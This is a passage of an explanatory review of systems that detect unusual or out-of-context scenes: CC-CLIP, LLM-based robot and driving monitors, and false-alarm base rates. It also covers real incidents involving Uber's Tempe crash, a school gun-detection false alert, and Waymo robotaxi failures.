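The classifier might give the contents of a box a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "person". If the box is in a park, the graph network might give 0.95 and 0.05, a divergence of about 0.02. If the box is on a weight bench under a barbell, the network might give 0.1 and 0.9, a divergence of about 1.76. Janouskova and colleagues' recogniser discards this kind of disagreement, but this system uses it to flag the scene as unusual.

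To test the system, Acharya and colleagues pasted objects into COCO photographs where they didn't belong, or enlarged them to between two and five times their usual size. The full system had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.980, compared with 0.589 without the context graph. Adding the context graph lowered the network's accuracy at naming misplaced objects from 69 to 30 percent and raised its accuracy at naming ordinary ones from 77 to 98 percent. The drop for misplaced objects is expected, because the system relies on the context suggesting the wrong label for an object in order to flag it.

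The test may have been easier than it looks. Softmax confidence scored 0.043. If this is an AUROC, the classifier was nearly always more confident about the misplaced objects than about the ordinary ones, and reversing the score would have given 0.957. The pasted objects may have been larger or less hidden than their neighbours. On computer-generated indoor scenes from another collection, the full system scored only 0.709, even with the correct boxes and labels supplied.

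The test also uses a debatable idea of what is normal. It counts any animal indoors as out of context, including dogs and cats.

### Separating the subject from its surroundings

Mishra and colleagues built a detector called CC-CLIP to avoid the problem they had found with embeddings that blend a subject and its setting. It learns whether a subject is compatible with its surroundings, an approach they call conditional compatibility learning.

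CC-CLIP adds small trainable modules to a frozen CLIP network so that it produces three embeddings of each image. During training, text prompts pull one embedding towards the subject ("a photo of a dog"), one towards the surroundings and one towards the whole scene. A penalty discourages the three embeddings from becoming similar.

The user supplies the subject's name. From this the system computes two text embeddings, t₀ for phrases such as "a dog in a typical environment" and t₁ for phrases such as "a dog in an unusual place". It combines the three image embeddings into a weighted average z, with weights that depend on the image, and calculates

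s(x) = σ(sim(z, t₁) − sim(z, t₀))

where sim is cosine similarity and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means that the picture is closer to "unusual" than to "typical".

The training set was 23,000 generated pictures of 15 kinds of object and activity. On the 1,026 real photographs that Mishra and colleagues collected, the full system had an AUROC of 0.802. The table shows the results for versions with parts left out.

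| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CLIP without the added modules | 0.412 |
| Three image embeddings only | 0.655 |
| Three image embeddings, adapted text embeddings | 0.724 |
| Full system | 0.802 |
| Full system without the penalty for similar embeddings | 0.728 |
| Whole-scene embedding only | 0.605 |
| Subject embedding only | 0.632 |
| Surroundings embedding only | 0.589 |

Keeping the subject and surroundings apart explains only part of the improvement. Without the penalty, the three embeddings became nearly identical, yet the system still scored 0.728, well above the score of any single embedding. The embedding labelled "subject" also comes from the entire image, so it may contain information about the setting.

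Other CLIP-based detectors trained on the same pictures scored at most 0.615. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, scored 0.731 with no special training, by rating how normal each scene was from 0 to 10. The comparison included no large multimodal model, so it can't show whether a specialised design still outperforms the best general models of 2026.

Mishra and colleagues also tested CC-CLIP on Choi, Torralba and Willsky's 42 test images, and it got 40 right (95.24 percent). They quote 73.29 percent for the 2012 model, but no whole number of images out of 42 gives that percentage, so the two figures probably measure different things.

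One of CC-CLIP's false alarms was a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, a common arrangement that its training pictures didn't cover. The researchers also acknowledge that the method assumes a scene has one main subject, and they leave unresolved how to handle scenes that are unusual because of how several subjects interact.

### Detecting oddity from a model's descriptions

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Looking Glass*, start from the observation that vision-language models often make false or contradictory statements about strange pictures. Their method tries to turn this weakness into a signal:

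1. The vision-language model LLaVA receives the picture and writes several one-sentence facts about it. To make the facts varied, Rykov and colleagues use a search with five groups of candidate sentences and a penalty for repetition between groups.
2. A text encoder called DeBERTa computes an embedding for each fact.
3. A small trained network gives each fact a weight and averages the embeddings.
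4. A classifier converts the average into a probability that the picture violates common sense.

Only the last two steps require training. The researchers tested the method on 102 odd and 102 normal pictures from WHOOPS! and on a larger dataset of their own, WEIRD. To make WEIRD, they gave GPT-4o examples of odd and normal captions, starting with ones from WHOOPS!, and asked it for new pairs. They then used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make the pictures. Manual filtering reduced 2,000 samples to 824, covering 181 kinds of oddity.

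WEIRD is closer to the bench-pressing dog than most collections of misplaced objects are. The examples given to GPT-4o included a cat solving an equation on a blackboard and an octopus in a suit, both animals in human roles.

The table gives the share of pictures that each system correctly classified as odd or normal. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| System | WHOOPS! | WEIRD |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 82.2% |
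| LLaVA (7B), asked whether the picture is unusual | 56.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 2, given LLaVA's facts | 73.0% | 82.9% |
| *Through the Looking Glass* | 73.5% | 87.6% |
| Linear classifier on LLaVA's (13B) activations | 73.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 81.6% |

The method might detect odd pictures, or only pictures that LLaVA describes poorly. A poor description would be an unreliable sign that a picture is odd, because a blurry picture of an ordinary gym could also lead to contradictory facts, and a model that described pictures better would produce fewer contradictions.

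Most of the evidence suggests that the method detects oddity. In the example Rykov and colleagues give, the fact with the highest weight is "The man is using a vacuum cleaner on the beach", which correctly describes the picture. The language model Gemma 2 reached 82.9 percent on WEIRD without any training on LLaVA's errors, when prompted only to say whether any of the facts contradicted common sense. The facts about odd pictures were also about as similar to each other as the facts about normal ones, but this is weaker evidence because two contradictory sentences can have similar wording.

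The method may also rely on style. LLaVA used at least one word such as "digital" or "rendering" for 270 unusual WEIRD pictures and 201 normal ones, although DALL-E 3 had drawn them all. The classifier could learn to treat such words as a sign that a picture is unusual. It also scores higher than people on WEIRD, which suggests that it learned something about how the dataset was made. When Rykov and colleagues trained it on WHOOPS! instead, it still scored 83.1 percent on WEIRD, but the two datasets are related.

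Changing the text encoder had a large effect on the WEIRD results. The original DeBERTa scored 59.9 percent, a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 78.0 percent, and a version trained on about 600 language tasks scored the full 87.6 percent. All three received the same facts from LLaVA, so those facts were of little use without an encoder that could represent what they implied.

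The linear classifier uses the activations of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA instead of the written facts. It reached 85.3 percent on WEIRD when the model received only the picture. The same model was right 58.4 percent of the time when asked whether the pictures were unusual. Its activations therefore contained much more usable information about whether a picture was unusual than its answers did. Some of this information could again be about style, but the classifier still reached 75.0 percent on WHOOPS! after training only on WEIRD.

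### Giving a language model a list of objects

The driving monitor built by Elhafsi and colleagues, which did better than two standard detectors at finding misplaced objects, keeps recognition and judgement separate. Twice a second, an object detector called OWL-ViT matches the camera image to phrases such as "a car on the road". The researchers made these phrases in advance by combining a list of objects with a list of positions. A language model, text-davinci-003, then answers four questions about each phrase:

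- Is this common to see while driving?
- Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
- Can the vehicle drive safely near it?
- Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

In a worked example in the prompt, a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon, which counts as an anomaly because the car might mistake it for a green traffic light. Few people would find the balloon strange, so "anomaly" here means something that could mislead the car.

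Wording caused some of the errors. The phrase "house on the sidewalk" meant a house beside the pavement, but the language model read it as a house blocking the way. The model also did not flag a stop sign on a billboard as unusual, because cars should obey stop signs. Changing the order of the phrases reversed the model's answer in two of the examples the researchers examined.

A second experiment shows that a scene can look misleading without causing a failure. A robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. In half of the 500 trials, this object resembled a block or bowl. One example was a spatula with a square purple head, lying among purple blocks. The language model flagged 86 percent of the lookalikes and 16 percent of the neutral objects, while a detector that measured how well a network could reconstruct the image flagged 51 percent and 24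 percent.

However, the language model's alarms did not predict whether the robot would fail. In the trials with misleading objects, it raised an alarm in 83 percent of the failures and 90 percent of the successes. Elhafsi and colleagues note that the robot failed in about 30 percent of trials even with no extra object, often for no clear reason.

Later systems still use a language model but give it different input. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds descriptions of the whole scene and asks several models for a verdict and a confidence score. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) drops the list and gives the image directly to a vision-language model, which may answer only "Normal" or "Anomaly". It defines an anomaly as a violation of rules in the prompt, regardless of how likely the scene is. Whoever writes the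 rules therefore decides what counts as unusual, and a dog lifting weights is labelled "Normal" unless a rule covers it.

### Combining a fast check with slow reasoning

A moving robot can't always wait for a language model to reason, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into two stages.

The fast stage compares the current scene with a store of scenes in which the robot worked normally. It converts the list of visible objects into a text embedding and calculates how similar it is to the closest stored embeddings. To set the threshold, the researchers score each stored scene against the others and choose a value that 95 percent of the scores don't exceed. With 100 stored scenes, about five would count as unusual.

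If the score is above the threshold, a language model decides whether the anomaly matters. Meanwhile, the robot follows a path that keeps its emergency routes available. In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, a drone using this planner always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the language model's delay and didn't keep emergency routes available succeeded in 15 percent of flights.

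Detecting the objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's onboard computer, while getting a step-by-step answer from GPT-4 over the network took almost 19 seconds. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check because the drone had not encountered one before, and the language model's output correctly directed the drone to land anyway.

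The second stage matters because many new things are harmless. In a simulated air-taxi task, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose an emergency response for 89 percent of dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of harmless ones. Without that reasoning, the figures were 65 and 6 percent.

Sinha and colleagues also tested several versions of the fast check on the driving scenes from the earlier study:

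| Method | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD | 40% | 6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-3, reasoning about the object list | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning about the image | 89% | 10% |
| CLIP image embedding | 86% | 5% |
| Mistral text embedding | 95% | 5% |

The text embedding did best, but it had the advantage of object lists that the researchers had corrected, whereas GPT-3 apparently used uncorrected ones. When Mistral also used uncorrected lists, its average accuracy was 70 percent.

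Later designs change the input or the reference it is compared with. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) adapts the fast check to ships. GPT-4o summarises each camera image in one sentence about navigation, and the system compares that sentence with descriptions of normal scenes. The prompt tells GPT-4o to leave out people on board, which avoids irrelevant alarms but also omits anything strange they are doing. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) found that querying reasoning models during operation gave poor accuracy and took more than 50 times as long as its own safety check.

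*Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) reverses the comparison by having the fast check look for objects that resemble past causes of trouble. After something disturbs a robot, a vision-language model infers the cause, and the system stores an embedding of it for later checks. This could help a robot avoid repeating a mistake, but the fast check can't flag an oddity that doesn't resemble any stored cause.

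### Effects of recognition errors

All these systems depend on recognising objects correctly. Three sets of experiments measured how much recognition errors worsened their results by comparing each system's normal results with those it produced when researchers supplied the correct objects.

| System | Measure | Correct objects supplied | Own recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues' graph network | AUC | 0.980 | 0.771 |
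| Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor | Anomalies caught | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor | False alarms | 8% | 22% |
| Sinha and colleagues' check with Mistral | Accuracy | 94% | 70% |

Part of the loss in the driving experiments came from the simulator, whose graphics differ from the photographs that OWL-ViT trained on. The detector sometimes labelled an ordinary stop sign "an image of a stop sign", the phrase meant to trigger an alarm.

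For the graph network, replacing the correct labels with predicted ones lowered the AUC from 0.980 to 0.897. The rest of the loss came from also having to find the objects. A detector of unusual scenes therefore needs a recogniser that the setting does not easily mislead. If the recogniser labels the dog under the barbell as a person, the later stages cannot detect that the scene is unusual.

### Knowledge of what is normal

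The systems use different sources to determine what is normal. The graph network learns from photographs, Elhafsi and colleagues rely on a language model's general knowledge, and Sinha and colleagues' fast check uses the robot's past experience. That experience is the most specific of these sources, but it can be too narrow.

Sinha and colleagues showed this by removing normal scenes from the store if they came from routes where anomalies also occurred, so the car had to judge unfamiliar roads. False alarms rose from 5 to 57 percent with CLIP image embeddings and from 5 to 19 percent with Mistral text embeddings. Both still caught at least 96 percent of the anomalies. The researchers attribute CLIP's errors to small visual differences between the routes, which a list of objects leaves out.

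The variety of the stored scenes mattered more than their number. In text-only tests, accuracy rose steadily with the share of normal objects and combinations that appeared in the store, while adding more scenes of the same kind helped less and less. For a gym's camera, a week of footage that includes cleaners, children and a guide dog would probably be more useful than a year of footage of people lifting weights.

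Setting the threshold also requires examples of normal scenes. In the air-taxi test, the fast check with Mistral was 83 percent accurate with the threshold at the 75th percentile of the stored scores and 94 percent accurate at the 95th. But the results on the unfamiliar routes show that a threshold chosen to flag 5 percent of known scenes may flag a much larger share of new ones.

CC-CLIP learns from examples of both normal and odd pictures. When it was trained on normal pictures alone, its AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.704. However, a designer has to guess which kinds of oddity to include in the training examples.

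### The bench-pressing dog in each design

None of these tests includes the bench-pressing dog, but the way each system works suggests how it would respond. The table covers four pictures: a dog lying near a barbell, a dog lifting one, a man in a dog costume lifting one, and a gym with a poster of a weightlifting dog. A system should not flag the costume or the poster as a dog lifting weights.

| Design | Dog near barbell | Dog lifting barbell | Man in dog costume | Poster of the dog |
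|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Flags it if dogs are rare in gyms | Probably flags it | Flags it if the classifier labels him "dog" | Flags it if the detector finds the printed dog |
| CC-CLIP | Probably flags it | Probably flags it | Depends on whether the user names a dog or a person | Probably passes it if the user names a person in the gym |
| *Through the Looking Glass* | May pass it | Flags it if the facts mention the lifting | May flag it | May flag it |
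| Language model with object list | Probably passes it | Flags it if a phrase describes the lifting | Passes it if a phrase mentions the costume | Passes it if a phrase mentions the poster |
| Fast check with slow reasoning | Fast check flags it if dogs are new there | Fast check probably flags it | Reasoning may explain it | Reasoning may explain it |

The dog costume would be especially hard for the graph network to handle. Its classifier might label the costumed person "dog", while the bench and barbell correctly suggest a person. The system would treat this disagreement as evidence of an anomaly.

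A dog lying near a barbell and a dog lifting one differ in the role the dog plays. The graph network uses positions and sizes, unlike the co-occurrence score used by Gairola and colleagues, so it could learn that the figure between a bench and a raised bar is usually a person. But positions alone don't show whether that figure is lifting the bar. CC-CLIP doesn't separately represent who is doing what, and would probably flag the dog in either case, mainly because the dog is in a gym.

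Designs that use text can represent who does what, since "a dog lifts a barbell while a man watches" differs from "a man lifts a barbell while a dog watches". This works only if the description includes the action. Elhafsi and colleagues' phrases combine objects with positions, so their monitor would need a larger vocabulary to report the lifting. A vision-language model can write the phrase without having it on a list, but as the caption tests showed, it may leave out the detail that makes the picture odd. The fast check may also miss the difference between the two sentences, because they contain the same words and their embeddings may be close.

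The reasoning stage could also dismiss the real dog. The language model in Sinha and colleagues' system assesses whether an anomaly endangers the robot's task, and a dog lifting weights wouldn't endanger a drone's landing. A system meant to report strange scenes would have to determine whether the scene is odd and whether a costume, poster or advertisement explains it. The published tests of the reasoning stage cover only the safety decision.

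## Records of machines meeting unusual situations

Tests include only the unusual scenes their designers thought of, but machines in use also encounter others. After a serious failure, investigators or companies sometimes publish what the machine recorded. The best of these accounts show what the machine recognised, whether it treated the situation as unusual, and what it did next.

### The Tempe collision

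On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the car's output almost second by second.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Pedestrians and bicycles are common on roads, but a person on foot beside a bicycle, crossing where there was no crosswalk, was less usual. The car could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Most of its labels for the woman came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so this was not purely a failure of image recognition.

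| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
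| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, which showed that the woman was moving sideways across the road. Each new label therefore made her look like an object that had just appeared.

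The label "pedestrian" might not have been enough either. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never gave the woman that label, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Nothing in the published record suggests that the car detected that the scene was unusual. Its software used the label "other", but predicted that objects with this label would not move, when an unknown object arguably calls for more caution. The repeated label changes were also a warning sign, and a monitor could have slowed the car in response. But labels may often change for ordinary objects at a distance. The NTSB doesn't report how often they did, so it's unclear how many false alarms such a monitor would have raised.

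A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could just have let Uber's car stop in time. The car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could increase at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from these limits gives a stopping distance of 42 metres at the car's speed of 44.6 mph.

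Uber's self-driving car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its software was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. Uber told the NTSB that it had adopted the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

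The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. This was a simpler failure than inattentional blindness, since she wasn't looking at the road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Uber later changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't prevent a collision.

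### False alarms when odd scenes are rare

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, even if its solution was not. Let b be the share of scenes that are unusual, h the share of those that a detector catches, and f the share of ordinary scenes that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is then

p = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

If one scene in 10,000 is unusual, a detector that catches 95 percent of unusual scenes and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones will produce 95 correct alerts and 49,995 false ones per million scenes. Only about 0.2 percent of its alerts will be right. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 percent, there will be about 100 false alerts, and roughly half of all alerts will be right. As a rule of thumb, for half its alerts to be right, a detector that catches nearly all unusual scenes needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the share of scenes that are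 unusual.

The best fast checks in the driving simulations of the previous section had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which is 500 times the 0.01 percent needed here. A monitor that checks the road twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour. It would raise about 360 false alarms an hour at 5 percent, and about one every 83 minutes at 0.01 percent. In practice, false alarms would come in clusters, because consecutive frames are similar.

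A designer can reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether an alarm persists, which is partly why Uber used a one-second delay. But a car at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in that second.

The share of alerts that must be right depends on the response they trigger. If a response does harm c and prevents harm L, it is worthwhile on average when p, the share of alerts that are right, is greater than c/L. If a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as easing off the accelerator, slowing down is worthwhile when more than 0.1 percent of alerts are right, and even the first detector meets this standard. Hard braking in traffic can cause a crash. If it is a tenth as harmful as the collision it might prevent, more than 10 percent of alerts must be right, and only the second detector is good enough.

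### A crisp packet at a school

An alert can be especially harmful when it may bring armed police. Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a system that searches camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School who was holding a crisp packet. The student told WMAR, in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

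Human reviewers had already caught the mistake. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 pm and safety staff cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

The state's inspector general for education later investigated. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the video, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert. The inspector general recommended that the schools review how many people receive alerts and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages.

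Accounts of what triggered the alert differ. The company blamed lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. The inspector general found that the trigger was the position and angle of the student's hand, with the object extending slightly beyond his fingers. In both accounts, the system mistook an ordinary scene, a student holding a snack, for a dangerous one. It was designed to detect a particular kind of object, not to judge whether a scene was unusual.

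Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent had required a call to the police. Such a low rate is expected when real guns are rare, though an alert that requires a call doesn't necessarily involve a real gun. The low rate is also why the schools have people check each alert. At Kenwood the check took two minutes and its result was correct, but the alert had already gone to people who could act on it without knowing that result.

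### From unusual inputs to system failures

A detector's score is a poor guide to consequences like these. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), some of the researchers behind the two-stage robot monitor argue that roboticists should ask whether an unusual input will make the whole system perform badly. They imagine a delivery drone whose vision network misses objects that weren't in its training data. Missing an unfamiliar breed of bird far away would probably do no harm, but missing a nearby tree could make the drone crash.

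Sinha and colleagues distinguish a change in the data distribution from what they call functional uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a particular model will give a good answer to a particular input. The term "out-of-distribution" tends to blur the two. A model can fail on a rare input even if the distribution hasn't changed, because its finite training set contained too few such cases. It can also handle a new input well. A monitor should therefore estimate how an error would affect later decisions, and it can use other sensors to do so.

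By this standard, the bench-pressing dog is a harmless anomaly for a car passing the gym window. The same dog lying in the road matters a great deal, although it is a much less strange sight. The argument changes which misses and false alarms count for a robot, but someone looking for strange pictures still needs oddity detection.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor signals that its perception is unreliable. The fallback action can itself be dangerous, for example if a drone with poor sensing lands on a busy road. A car's main options are to stop, slow down, ask a person or carry on, and recent robotaxi incidents show how each can go wrong.

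### Stopping and asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. The cars therefore recognised the dark signals and, at least when they asked for confirmation, responded with extra caution.

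This worked for much of the day. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that from about 5 pm requests were well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stood waiting at intersections, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

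A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, and cars send 50 a minute. The backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an answer to begin.

The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describe an ambulance that a disabled Waymo car delayed by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

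Hundreds of traffic signals going dark at once is a collective anomaly, even though one dark signal is only a minor oddity. No single car's camera could show all of it. Sinha and colleagues had warned that a robot's inputs are correlated over time, so errors may come in long runs. In San Francisco, the inputs were also correlated across a fleet. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation.

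Asking a person for help can fail even when the person answers promptly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no cause for the wrong answer, so it's unclear whether the worker had a poor view, too little time or some other problem.

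### Slowing down and carrying on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The flood carried the car into a creek, as Navarro and Clayton reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

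This case is nearly the opposite of Tempe, because the car identified the hazard and responded to it, but its response was wrong. Slowing down is often a good compromise, since it does little harm if the alarm is false and gives the system more time if it's real, but it doesn't help much if the car then drives into deep water.

Waymo first responded by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, rather than by improving detection. Sinha and colleagues recommend this general approach because a robot that avoids conditions it handles badly needs its monitors and fallbacks less often. However, it also means the service covers less ground in bad weather.

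Cars can also recognise the parts of a situation but misjudge it and carry on. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then moved off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software change that altered how the cars predicted what others would do. The software could treat a car yielding to a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

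On two days in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing motorway ramps and into planned construction zones, six times in all. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to the cars failing to recognise the zones, giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The updated software improves recognition and also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The car can therefore respond before it has reached a definite classification, which Uber's system in Tempe could not do.

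### What incident records leave out

Incidents become public mainly because something went wrong. A car that stops at a flood and turns round is rarely reported, so these records don't show what share of unusual situations cars handle well. The figure of 7,000 dark traffic signals is an exception, but Waymo published it while defending itself against criticism.

Even with that number, a failure rate is hard to calculate. Between noon and 11 pm on the day of the power cut, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. But congestion, other drivers and routine traffic caused some of the stops, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give the share of dark signals that the cars failed to handle.

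Companies also control much of the evidence. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January 2026, a Waymo representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing emergency vehicles. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential and released it three weeks later. The city still can't see where each stop happened or how long it lasted.

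Public records are also incomplete. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars during ten hours of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes incidents involving public transport were heavily undercounted because staff prioritized keeping services running. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four.

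Most accounts also include little about what happened inside the system. The NTSB obtained the changing labels and predicted paths in Tempe, but the flood report has only one sentence on what the car detected. It gives no confidence score or indication of whether the software treated the flood as an anomaly or as a familiar type of hazard, so the same sentence could describe two systems that worked quite differently.

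A better record would include unusual scenes that caused no harm. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot that saves data only after a failure will miss most of its components' errors, which are far more common than failures of the whole system. But a robot can't store everything, and if it saves only the scenes its own monitor flags, the record will omit those the monitor misses. Saving some scenes at random would help, although if one scene in 10,000 is unusual, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average.
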